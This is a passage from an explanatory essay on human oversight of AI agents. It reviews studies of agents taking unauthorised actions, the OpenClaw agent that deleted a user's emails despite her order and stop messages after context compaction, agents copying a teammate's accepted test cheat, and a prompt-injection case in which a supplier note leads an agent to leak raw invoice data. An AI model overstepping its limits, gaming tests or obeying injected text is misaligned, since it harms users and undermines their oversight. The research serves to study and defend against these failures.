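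Zhang and colleagues collected 44 documented cases of agents overstepping and developed them into 286 tasks. For each task, they wrote down the user's instruction, what would count as completing it, and specific actions the user had not authorised. In one task, the agent may consult a forum about a programming error but may not post from the user's account. The agent could always finish the task without the unauthorised actions, but no access control blocked them.

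The study covered four models at two levels of reasoning effort, each in three agent programs, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents took at least one unauthorised action in 19.2% of the runs. The rate varied from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations of model, effort level and program.

| Condition | Runs with an unauthorised action | Compared with | Runs with an unauthorised action |
|---|---|---|---|
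| High reasoning effort | 19.1% | Low reasoning effort | 19.3% |
| Ordinary pressure | 23.5% | Malicious instructions | 17.6% |
| Overstepping does direct harm | 17.9% | Overstepping does no direct harm | 20.8% |
| Agent consulted the user first | 14.0% | Agent did not | 21.6% |

"Ordinary pressure" includes vague instructions and tempting items just outside the task. These caused agents to overstep more often than planted malicious instructions did, so defences against attackers would not be enough. The difference between harmful and harmless overstepping could easily be due to chance. But harmless cases made up more than a third of the overstepping, and a test for damage alone would have missed them. Agents also overstepped in 19.1% of the runs they completed, so completing the task was no sign of good conduct.

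Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped less often, whatever the model or agent program. Asking may not have caused the difference, because agents that tend to ask may also be more cautious in other ways. The simulated user also always answered and had instructions to refuse anything unauthorised, whereas a busy manager who gets many questions a day might just say yes.

Zhang and colleagues built the tasks around situations known to lead agents astray, so the 19.2% is not an estimate for everyday work. It may also be too low for these tasks, since the judge counted only the unauthorised actions on each task's list. The agents were following requests, without an approved plan. A plan with explicit limits might well reduce overstepping, as such limits helped the automatic checks that Yang and colleagues tested.

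### An order lost in a crowded inbox

Each run in that study had a five-minute limit. On longer jobs, an agent can lose the text it is supposed to follow, because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a session nears the limit of this window, the agent's software typically replaces most of the history with a summary, in a step developers call compaction.

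This apparently caused an incident in February 2026. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an OpenClaw agent to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. According to her posts, which Willison (2026) reproduces, she added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting emails anyway. She sent it several messages from her phone telling it to stop, but it carried on, and she had to run to the computer that hosted it.

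Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the arrangement had worked for weeks in a test inbox. Yue said that the size of her real inbox triggered compaction, and that the agent lost her order in the process.

That is plausible, but it rests on her account, which she was not sure was complete. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files but might have missed something. Reports also differ on the damage. Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), the agent later told Yue that it remembered the order and had violated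 it. This is weak evidence that the agent had retained the order throughout, because her question had just brought the order up.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) re-created the situation with a different model and a simulated inbox. The agent deleted no emails before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction, when a scripted user told it to continue, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them.

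Only 25 of the 100 summaries kept the order. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the order was lost (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where it was kept (8%). When the researchers had the user repeat the order straight after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. Losing the order clearly made deletions more likely, but the agent sometimes deleted emails even when it had the order.

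### What summaries drop and what they add

Summaries seem to lose limits more often than goals. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 269 instructions that users had given in 44 real coding sessions. The next summary preserved 81% of them. It lost about 6% of the instructions on what to build, compared with about 36% of those on how to work and 37% of those on what to leave alone.

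Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue the task, which it can do without a prohibition. An agent can also work out what it is building from its files, while a prohibition may exist only in the conversation. Repeated compaction loses more prohibitions. In a separate test with three rules against cheating, summaries lacked about one rule after the first compaction and about two after the tenth, although the software's instructions were to preserve constraints. The number of rules missing per summary ranged from about 0.5 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 2.7 for GPT-5.3-Codex, so newer models may lose fewer.

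A summary can also contain an approval that nobody gave. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) had two small open models work on simulated office and coding tasks, with a separate record of what they were allowed to do. False approvals appeared in 0.1% of one model's summaries and 1.3% of the other's. In one case, a person had approved a name change and then withdrawn the approval, but the summary recorded it as still valid under a condition. The agent made the change in two of four reruns using that summary, and in none when Chu replaced the false sentence with neutral text.

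Across two sets of reruns, removing such sentences cut unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 out of 120 runs. In a later set, the drop was smaller, from 17 to 11 out of 48. False approvals were rare, and larger models may write fewer of them. But false approvals extend the problem of self-written instructions, because the agent also writes the record of the approval, often without anyone reading it.

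One remedy is to store constraints separately from the summary. Wang and colleagues had a small model read only the user's messages, list any lasting constraints and attach the list after each compaction. Ordinary summaries kept 17% of the constraints on average in their main tests, while the separate lists kept more than 90%. The researchers built many of the test conversations by joining shorter ones on similar topics, which may have made the task harder for ordinary summaries. On questions with two possible answers, models with the lists chose the one that respected the constraint at least 93% of the time, up from about 54%.

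Yue's agent offered a simpler version of this remedy after the incident. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, the agent said it would save her order as a permanent rule in its memory file, which survives compaction.

Summaries tend to omit instructions like the office manager's exception for legal records, so she should save the exception in a context file as well as in the plan. The access limits Willison prefers would protect the records even if the exception were missing from the agent's context.

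## Having someone else write the draft

In independent drafting, someone other than the agent that will do the work writes the instruction, or a rival version of it, without seeing the agent's draft. This gives the office manager something to compare the agent's plan with, so she is more likely to notice if it makes no exception for the firm's legal records. Without that exception, an agent that follows the approved plan exactly will still delete the records.

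### Four ways to divide the writing

The easiest version needs no second system. Before she opens the plan, the manager writes a few acceptance criteria, which are short statements of what must be true when the work is finished. She might write that the bill must fall by a quarter and that the accountants must still be able to find anything an auditor could ask for. Then she looks for the step in the plan that satisfies each criterion. Most people can write a few criteria like these even if they could never write the whole plan, though the criteria will leave out whatever they don't think of.

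She could also give her original request to a second model, which writes its own plan. A program then lists the differences between the two plans, and she decides how to resolve each one. The agent therefore loses the advantage of being the only one making proposals. This method differs from an automatic check, which compares actions with what she has already approved. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes a similar project in which software engineers started with two independently written specifications, compared them mathematically, and repaired the faults this exposed before anyone wrote the software.

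Another option is to have one system write the plan and a different one carry it out. The second system has only the text to go on, so it may ask what a vague line such as "remove inactive files" means, when the system that wrote it would not need to ask. The drafter also gains nothing by making the task easy or the measure of success generous, because another system will do the work. But the second system is unlikely to notice if the plan omits an exception.

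Finally, a person with no stake in the outcome can review the text before the manager approves it. This is most useful when whoever wrote the draft could benefit from its contents.

### Two plans for one folder

Suppose the manager gives a second model her request to cut the cost of the shared folder, along with permission to look at the files but not change them. It doesn't see the agent's plan. When it has finished, she gets this list of differences:

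| Question | Agent's plan | Rival plan |
|---|---|---|
| What happens to old files? | Permanent deletion | Move to cheaper storage |
| Which files count as old? | Unopened for one year | Unopened for two years |
| Are there exceptions? | None | Payroll and contracts, in case the firm must keep them |

The missing exception now shows up as a row with an answer on one side and "None" on the other. The table also brings back the option of cheaper storage. She could combine the agent's one-year cut-off with the rival's exceptions instead of choosing one or the other.

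The system that compares the plans should leave the decisions to her. *Use agents to expose interface ambiguity*, a set of teaching slides from the University of Texas at Austin, recommends a similar procedure with a single agent. The agent lists the cases that the instructions don't settle, explains the consequences of each possible answer, and marks every choice for the person's approval. The person then decides on the choices that users of the software would notice.

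Comparing plans helps only if they differ where one of them is wrong. If both models had taken "unopened" to mean "unneeded" and proposed deletion, the table would have had a single row, about one year versus two. The manager might then have trusted the purge more because two systems had recommended it.

### How much a second drafter adds

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. The arithmetic is the same for two drafters who miss the same problem. If they miss it with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the probability that both miss it is

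*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Suppose each misses a problem 20% of the time. If their misses are independent (ρ = 0), both miss it 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5, both miss it 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12% of the time.

| Correlation between misses | Both drafters miss the problem | Share of the agent's misses that the rival avoids |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 60% |
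| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

Even at a correlation of 0.5, a rival draft is worth having, since it cuts the problems that nobody raises from 20 in 100 to 12. But a manager who assumed the two drafts missed problems independently would expect only 4. The table is optimistic because it assumes that she notices every difference between the drafts and resolves it correctly.

The drafters' accuracy matters as well as how different they are. If each drafter missed a problem only 10% of the time, both would miss it 5.5% of the time at the same correlation of 0.5. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models and found that choosing a partner from a different model family helped surprisingly little. With one method of reading the models' judgements from their internal activity, a partner from a different family lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but reduced shared errors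 only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With another method, shared errors rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

### Programs that failed together

Engineers once hoped to make software extremely reliable by having separate teams write the same program and using the majority result. This depended on the programs failing independently, which Knight and Leveson tested. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, for a simple anti-missile system that decides whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and ran every program on the same million random cases.

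Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the cases. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, while independent failures at their individual rates would have produced only about 126. About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of those possibilities.

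Knight and Leveson suggested, among other explanations, that some parts of a problem are harder than others and lead different people to the same mistake. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug. Supporters of the voting method disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

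Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents. Their 48 programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Programs from several companies' agents made the same geometrical error. They drew the circle through three points when they needed the smallest circle containing them, which is sometimes different. Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 cases for a single program to 131 for a group of three.

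The manager doesn't need to take a vote among drafts, because a disagreement between two is enough to make her stop and look. The Airbus A310 used two programs in this way to control its slats and flaps. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount for long enough, the system disconnected and backup procedures kept the flight safe.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Language models from different companies share many errors, so using another company's model does not guarantee an independent draft. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

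That pattern has continued in newer models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to judge which of two answers was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the researchers' measure, the three provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

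Leading models shared far fewer errors with small open-weight models, with a correlation of only 0.07. That low overlap is an advantage in a rival drafter, but the small models in this test were right only about two-thirds of the time. Many of their disagreements would come from their own mistakes, and the manager would have to work out which.

Asking the same model again is easier still, but it works less well. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for 224 contest problems. A vote among five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five came from one model, the vote achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, even when it asked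 for an unconventional solution. Knight and Leveson had made a similar criticism of an earlier project, calling its independence "syntactic only" because one person had written all its specifications in three different languages.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 67 models all failed on the same 17 of 330 problems, so adding more of them to the panel would not have helped with those 17.

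These studies used questions with right answers, whereas the manager's request is vague. The Texas slides include a small test closer to her situation. Six agents, five of them versions of Claude, built a program that gives each customer a balance of tokens and deducts some for each request. The instructions didn't say what to do if the number to deduct was negative. Five of the six programs accepted a negative number, and in four of them this pushed the customer's balance above its limit. Five also told customers to try again later when their request was too large to ever succeed. The agents agreed because they followed the same programming conventions, and none of them could know a policy that the author hadn't written down. Two models could agree for the same reason that old files are safe to delete.

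A person may be a more independent second drafter. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The models were fairly old, and people share blind spots too, as Knight and Leveson's programmers did. I think the second drafter's knowledge matters more than whether it is human. The firm's accountant would write a useful rival plan because she knows which records auditors ask for, but a model that had read the firm's retention policy might do nearly as well.

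### Keeping the agent's draft out of sight

A rival drafter who reads the agent's plan first may repeat its mistakes. The clearest evidence comes from software tests, which are supposed to check a program independently. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected faulty programs written by AI models and had models write tests for the same tasks. Tests written before any code existed caught 25% of the faults, while tests written after the faulty code caught 14%. Both figures are low partly because the researchers chose hard-to-find faults. Asking the model to reason step by step didn't remove the effect.

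*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) shows how this happens. A function meant to check whether two pieces of text were the same wrongly reported a difference when they were stored in different formats. A model that read the function took this for the intended behaviour and wrote a test that required the wrong answer. When the researchers replaced the code with a description of the function's purpose, the model's test exposed the bug. Adding the description without removing the code was not enough. The manager should likewise write her acceptance criteria before she reads the plan, and give the rival model only her request.

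Seeing another agent's work can also change whether an agent follows the rules. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so they could pass it only by cheating. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. The rate was 94% among agents that saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, and 4% among those that saw only honest work.

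Marking the cheat as rejected gave limited protection. In one experiment an AI reviewer turned down 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated anyway. Vaid suggests that acceptance may look like permission, and that the cheat also gives the agent a working method to reuse. A rival drafter would get a ready-made method from the agent's plan even if the manager attached a note saying she disliked it.

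Copying a cheat differs somewhat from copying an honest mistake, and models varied a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But these agents had an explicit rule against the cheat, while a plan that fails to account for legal records breaks no rule given to the rival drafter. Hiding the agent's plan from the rival drafter has no downside, so there is little reason to risk showing it.

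### Gifts to the person who wrote the will

Courts are especially suspicious of a will when the person who drafted it benefits from it. The California Law Revision Commission's *Donative Transfer Restrictions* (2008) traces the state's rule to 1993, when reports emerged that a lawyer had been drafting elderly clients' estate plans with large gifts to himself and his colleagues. Under section 21380 of the California Probate Code, courts presume that a gift to the person who drafted the document resulted from fraud or undue influence. This presumption is conclusive against the drafter, so even evidence that the client wanted to make the gift can't rebut it.

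The code allows exceptions, such as section 21382's exemption for gifts to close relatives. Section 21384 is the most relevant here. It lifts the presumption if an independent lawyer reviews the document. The lawyer must advise the client without any heir or proposed beneficiary present, and explain how the gift would affect her heirs and anyone who stood to benefit under an earlier will. The lawyer must also try to find out whether the gift results from fraud or undue influence, and then sign a certificate that it does not. Under section 21370, this lawyer must have no relationship with the beneficiary and gain nothing from the document. A lawyer who drafted the document can't certify it, except for a gift to the client's carer.

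When a storage company's agent recommends that a firm move its files to the company's most expensive service, the agent is in a similar position to a lawyer who writes himself into a client's will. The firm's manager may well want the service, but her signature on text the company's agent wrote is weak evidence that she does. Someone unconnected with the company should review the recommendation before she signs, and a second model from the same company would be a poor choice of reviewer. The rule for wills applies only to the gift to the lawyer, so a firm could likewise limit outside review to the steps that benefit the company that made the agent.

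The agent that drafted the purge had nothing to gain from it, so this kind of suspicion would not have caught the problem. The lawyer's method might have caught it. If a colleague had met with the manager without the agent and asked who would lose something under the plan, they would probably have thought of the accountants fairly quickly.

### What the extra draft costs

The second model has to investigate the folder again, which roughly doubles the cost of planning, though the added cost is usually small. The larger burden falls on the manager, who now has to read a list of differences as well as a plan. The extra reading is worthwhile for a permanent deletion, but usually not for a job she can easily undo.

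Many of the differences will also be trivial. Nogueira and colleagues found that programs by different models differed most in their wording and less in their logic. Two plans can likewise propose the same steps under different headings and in a different order. If thirty such differences surround the row about payroll, the manager may miss it. AI assistance doesn't reliably direct people to what matters, either. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which it helped code reviewers find additional minor problems but no additional serious ones.

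She can avoid most of this by comparing only what the plans would do. A program could apply both plans to a list of the forty thousand files, without touching the files themselves, and report the ones the plans treat differently, grouped by department. Differences in wording would disappear, and the payroll records would appear as one large group that the agent would delete and the rival would keep.

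Losing the information the agent has gathered is harder to avoid. After an hour in the folder, the agent may have found that a directory called "old" is part of the nightly backup. Another system drafting a plan from the request alone might propose archiving that directory, and a separate system that executes the agent's plan might lack the agent's reason for leaving it out. According to Kamalı and colleagues, code reviewers often lack the author's reasons for a change, and understanding that context is their main difficulty.

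The manager could pass on the agent's findings and withhold its proposals. One of Vaid's results slightly supports this. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of new problems within the same conversation. A fresh agent working only from their written notes cheated on 39%, close to the 32% for agents in the same conversation that had not seen one. Findings can still carry assumptions. A table of files sorted by the date someone last opened them suggests that this date should decide which ones to keep, so the rival should look through the folder and write its own plan before it reads the agent's notes.

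## Checking that the person who approves has understood

A rival plan can show the office manager that the payroll files need a decision, but she may still misread what her agent proposes to do with them. Most products let her press Accept even if she has. Before her approval takes effect, a comprehension check tests whether she understands what the draft would do.

### How a check would work

Suppose the firm requires a check before any permanent deletion. It could run like this:

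1. The agent finishes its plan and the manager reads it. The program keeps the Accept button locked.
2. A second model or a colleague writes a few questions, using the plan, her original request and read-only access to the folder.
3. The manager answers with the plan open in front of her, since the aim is to find out whether she can work out what it would do, not whether she has memorised it.
4. If she answers correctly, the button unlocks, and she can approve, change or reject the plan.
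5. If she gets an answer wrong, the program shows her the passage or evidence that settles the question. She can change the plan, and then she gets a new question on the same point. After a second wrong answer, the agent may do the rest of the job but must leave that step until someone has gone through it with her.

The agent that drafted the plan should not write the questions, because it would ask only about things it had already considered. It might also learn to ask easy ones if its developer rewards it for getting approvals.

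Questions about wording test very little. The manager can find the words "one year" in the plan without thinking about which files that covers. It is more useful to ask what the plan will cause, what it leaves out and what nobody has verified. For the storage folder, the three questions might be:

- An auditor asks for a 2019 payroll file that nobody has opened for two years. After the clean-up, what will the accountants find? (Nothing, because the plan deletes the file permanently and keeps no copy.)
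- If nobody has opened them for a year, which of these does the plan protect: signed contracts, tax records, both or neither? (Neither.)
- What did the agent check before it concluded that nobody needs these files? (Only the date when someone last opened each one.)

The first question would catch a manager who had read "remove" as "archive". The second depends on whether the question writer thinks of contracts and tax records, which a second model might overlook just as the agent did. The third needs no legal knowledge, so it could still expose the gap if the question writer overlooked those records too.

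The manager could answer all three questions correctly and still approve a bad plan, but she would be making a decision she understood, which is much closer to what Faden and Beauchamp mean by authorising something.

### What doctors learned from asking patients

Doctors use a similar method called teach-back. They ask patients to explain the treatment and its risks in their own words, correct any mistakes, and ask again. This makes the doctor responsible for explaining well, and it reveals when a patient has agreed without understanding.

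The evidence that checking understanding improves consent is encouraging but not very strong. In a 2004 review in *JAMA*, James Flory and Ezekiel Emanuel examined trials of ways to help people understand medical research before they joined it. Understanding improved in all five trials that quizzed people and corrected their answers, but Flory and Emanuel warned that people may have memorised the answers. In a 2010 trial led by Aaron Fink, with 575 surgical patients in American veterans' hospitals, "repeat back" raised comprehension scores by only about three percentage points.

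After a mistake, the program should ask the manager a new question, because she could answer the old one from memory. If it told her that the answer was "neither" and then repeated the question, a correct reply would show only that she had read the correction.

### Making people explain AI-written code

No published study appears to have made an agent wait until its reviewer passed a quiz on its plan. The nearest experiment tested people later, when an AI assistant had written code and they wanted to add it to their project.

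In *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*, Sankaranarayanan (2026) gave 78 novice programmers up to 90 minutes to build a course-scheduling app. A third worked without AI, a third used an AI assistant freely, and the rest had to explain each substantial block of AI-written code before adding it.

A model from a different company scored each explanation from 1 to 5. People needed at least a 3 to pass, which meant explaining both what the code did and why it worked. Anyone who scored lower got two or three guiding questions and tried again. People needed 2.4 attempts on average, and in 62% of the failed attempts they had only repeated their request or the names in the code.

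Sankaranarayanan then took away the AI, planted a fault in everyone's app and gave them 30 minutes to repair it. Sixteen of the 26 people who had explained their code succeeded, compared with 6 of the 26 who had used AI freely and 18 of the 26 who had worked by hand. The explanations had added about 16 minutes to a 48-minute job, and the two AI groups' apps worked about equally well.

That is a large difference, but the test may have favoured the people who wrote explanations. The program always prompted them to explain how the code handled "state updates", and the planted fault was in a state update, so they had practised on the subject of the test. Sankaranarayanan acknowledges that slowing people down may also have helped by itself. The experiment measured whether people could repair code, not whether they would have refused a bad plan.

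Developers can already use *PR Quiz*, a free tool by the developer dkamm that has a model write multiple-choice questions when someone approves a proposed code change. By default, the reviewer gets three attempts and ten minutes. Three attempts leave some room for guessing, and a hurried reviewer can ask another AI for the answers.

An employer could strengthen that temptation by using the scores to judge staff. Mitchell and colleagues warn that measuring the quality of people's oversight is a form of workplace surveillance. If the manager's wrong answers counted against her at her next appraisal, she would have a good reason to get help with the quiz and much less reason to admit that she was confused.

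### Questions with no right answer

A question can be useful even if nobody checks the answer. A "cognitive forcing function" is any part of an interface that makes people think before they continue, such as a requirement to make their own decision before seeing a machine's advice. In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that these functions made people less likely to follow bad advice from AI, although people tended to dislike the most effective ones.

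Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tried the idea on AI-written plans in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews, each with an AI's plan and the draft the AI had produced from it. Three of the plans contained a planted error, either a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps. Participants judged whether the work was ready, did an exercise and then judged it again.

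Participants in one group chose a step in the plan and said what the AI must have assumed to include it. A second group picked the most critical step and said what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both exercises, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

The question about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without making the task more demanding. But participants thought the what-if question was more helpful. Combining the two gave no clear benefit and may have done harm. So a check with one good question could work better than a longer one, and the questions users find most helpful may not be the ones that best reduce overreliance.

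This is the best support for including a question about unverified premises in the manager's check. Mitchell and colleagues propose a similar question for high-stakes approvals, "what assumption does this approval rest on?" But the people in the experiment could continue whatever they answered. They could also see the finished draft as well as the plan, whereas the manager has to judge a deletion before it happens.

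### Waypoint and the difference between confidence and understanding

People might understand a plan without a test if it were clear enough. Felder and colleagues built Waypoint, a tool for reviewing coding agents' plans, after interviewing ten practitioners, five of whom had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. One practitioner said that reading a skipped section would have saved 30 minutes later. Another had learned from repeated prompts to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

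A Waypoint plan starts with what the job includes and excludes, and lists any sources the agent could not reach. Each important assumption appears in its own box with the evidence for it. If the agent found no support for an assumption in the project's files, it must link the assumption to a later test or state what happens if the assumption is wrong. The plan also gives the reasons for major decisions and the alternatives the agent rejected. Each phase ends with criteria for success, some for the agent to test and others for a person to judge. Technical details are hidden until the reader opens them.

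The reviewer can attach a comment to any passage, reject an assumption, edit the text or add a criterion. In the storage plan, the manager would easily notice a box that read "Nobody needs files that have gone unopened for a year" and had no evidence beside it.

Sixteen developers each planned one feature with Waypoint and another with the ordinary plan mode of either Claude Code or Codex. Both features were for a bookmark manager whose code they had never seen. The developers stopped when they were ready to approve each plan, and Felder and colleagues later had agents carry out all 32 plans with no human help.

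| Measure | Waypoint | Ordinary plan mode |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to review and revise | 18.0 minutes | 8.2 minutes |
| Requests for tests or other evidence | 20 | 6 |
| Requests about what the software should do | 15 | 7 |
| Requests about the plan's presentation | 7 | 12 |
| Willingness to let the agent proceed, out of 5 | 3.88 | 3.38 |
| Traced requests that the agents carried out | 31 of 33 | 11 of 18 |

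The developers spent more than twice as long on the Waypoint plans, although that time includes the agent's revisions. They sent plans back 21 times with each tool, but with Waypoint they asked for more substantive changes and spent less effort making the plan readable. Review was still patchy, with developers making no requests in seven of the 32 sessions.

After each session, the developers answered a three-question quiz from memory. Their scores did not differ significantly between the tools, and neither did their ratings of how well they knew what the plan would change and why. Yet 15 of the 16 said Waypoint had helped them better understand what the agent would do, and they were more willing to let it proceed.

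This matters because greater confidence leads people to approve more plans, whether or not they have become better at judging them. Suppose 20 of 100 plans have a serious flaw and the reviewer cannot tell which. If a clearer layout raises her approval rate from 80% to 90%, she will approve 18 flawed plans instead of 16. The layout helps only if it leads her to fix or reject enough of the flawed ones. The additional requests about behaviour and tests suggest Waypoint may do this, but the study used no plans with planted flaws, so its results cannot show whether the developers would have caught such flaws.

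The quiz was also a fairly weak measure. Two of its three questions were about the software's existing code, and only one was about the plan. Only 16 people took it, so it could easily have missed a real improvement. The developers may also have had good reasons for their confidence, since they had seen the evidence behind each assumption and added their own tests. Felder and colleagues call this justified delegation.

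The last row of the table is more about whether agents follow the approved plan than whether the person approving it has understood it. All 32 implementations passed the tests of the required features, even though one agent working from an ordinary plan had stopped early and left out the planned web and mobile changes. The researchers therefore traced 51 requests that developers had added to the plans. Six of the seven requests that agents ignored under ordinary plan mode concerned tests, final checks or working in small stages. Waypoint instructs the agent to record evidence for each criterion it can test, which probably made those requests harder to skip. The requests also differed between the tools, so the two success rates are not directly comparable.

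After approval, Waypoint's agents also took longer and cost more, averaging 21.7 minutes and $4.15 per plan, compared with 15.0 minutes and $3.29 for the others.

### Showing people the consequence

Another experiment, reported in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), measured both what people understood and what they decided. It studied requests that look harmless unless the reviewer knows what the agent did earlier.

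In the main example, a user tells an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. Malicious text in a supplier's note then leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. When the agent asks to send report.csv to the auditor, the recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary. The user reviewing the request can recognise the problem only if she connects the file to the earlier copying and to her own instruction to send only totals.

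Their interface, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, makes that connection for her. It quotes her original restriction, shows the exact file and recipient, and explains in a sentence or two that the file came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. She can open the records behind each claim. Like Weng's Consent Integrity, the design does not rely on the agent's account of its actions. She decides whether the action breaks her rule.

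Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 volunteers and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. Each person decided on 12 requests, half of them unsafe, for 960 decisions in total.

| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Comprehension score | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact action added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
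| User's restriction and full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| Ledger, with the same facts organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

Unsafe approvals fell by 30.8 percentage points from the first interface to the last, and 22.5 of those points came from the two steps that added information. The ledger added no facts to the full log. After adjusting for differences between tasks and people, the researchers estimated that it reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Because the interval includes zero, the way the ledger organised the facts may have made no difference.

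People with more information understood more and approved fewer unsafe requests. This fits the idea behind comprehension checks, but nobody had to pass a test before deciding, so the study can't show what requiring one would do. Even with the ledger, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. In ordinary work, where unsafe requests are much rarer, they might well approve a larger share.

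A good summary can also create false confidence. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), which Hossain and colleagues cite, found that an interface that helped people find agents' errors faster also made them more confident when they were wrong. The ledger has a similar weakness. In separate tests, the program that detects consequences caught 89.2% of 120 violations, and a reviewer who relied on its summary would have little chance of noticing the rest.

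The same program was very effective when it blocked actions without asking anyone. For one agent, it cut the share of attacks that led to an unauthorised action from 43.3% to 5.0%. When a person has stated a limit that a machine can check, blocking violations is better than testing whether she will spot them. But the office manager never stated the limit on legal records, so there would have been no restriction to quote in the ledger.

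### When the draft is in a formal language

Reviewers have even more difficulty with specifications in a formal language. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people to decide whether an agent in a simulated game of capture the flag would stay safe and complete its task if it obeyed a set of formal rules. Some of the participants had used formal methods before.

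On average, participants judged 45% of the specifications correctly. They tended to assume that a specification was valid, so they judged the good ones more accurately than the bad ones, even though a safeguard is meant to catch the bad ones. People who knew formal methods were particularly likely to be overconfident, so Lahiri's example of experts who rated an incomplete specification "strong" was probably not a fluke.

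*STL: Still Tricky Logic*, a 2024 follow-up by Hurley and colleagues, tested whether active learning would help. Overall accuracy was higher, at 65%, but the learning exercises did not significantly improve it, even when people got feedback on their answers. The study used robot rules in one difficult notation, and a short specification for deleting files might be easier to follow. Still, quizzing people on a text they can't read is unlikely to teach them to read it.

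A check on a formal specification should therefore consist of questions in ordinary language about particular cases, similar to the questions about examples that TiCoder shows its users. The manager doesn't need to interpret a formula to say whether a 2019 payroll file should be kept. If a program works out what the specification would do with that file and her answer is different, either she has misunderstood the specification or the specification is wrong. She should not approve it until she knows which.

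### Saving checks for the decisions that need them

If the manager had to answer three questions about every plan, she would soon answer them as carelessly as she now clicks Accept. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited and concludes that sending her too many decisions can make an agent less safe. An attacker could deliberately wear her down by flooding her with requests.

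A simple calculation shows where a check is worthwhile. Let *q* be the chance that a plan contains a serious flaw which the reviewer would otherwise approve, *d* the chance that the check reveals it, *L* the loss if it goes ahead, and *c* the cost of the check. The check pays for itself if

*q* × *d* × *L* > *c*

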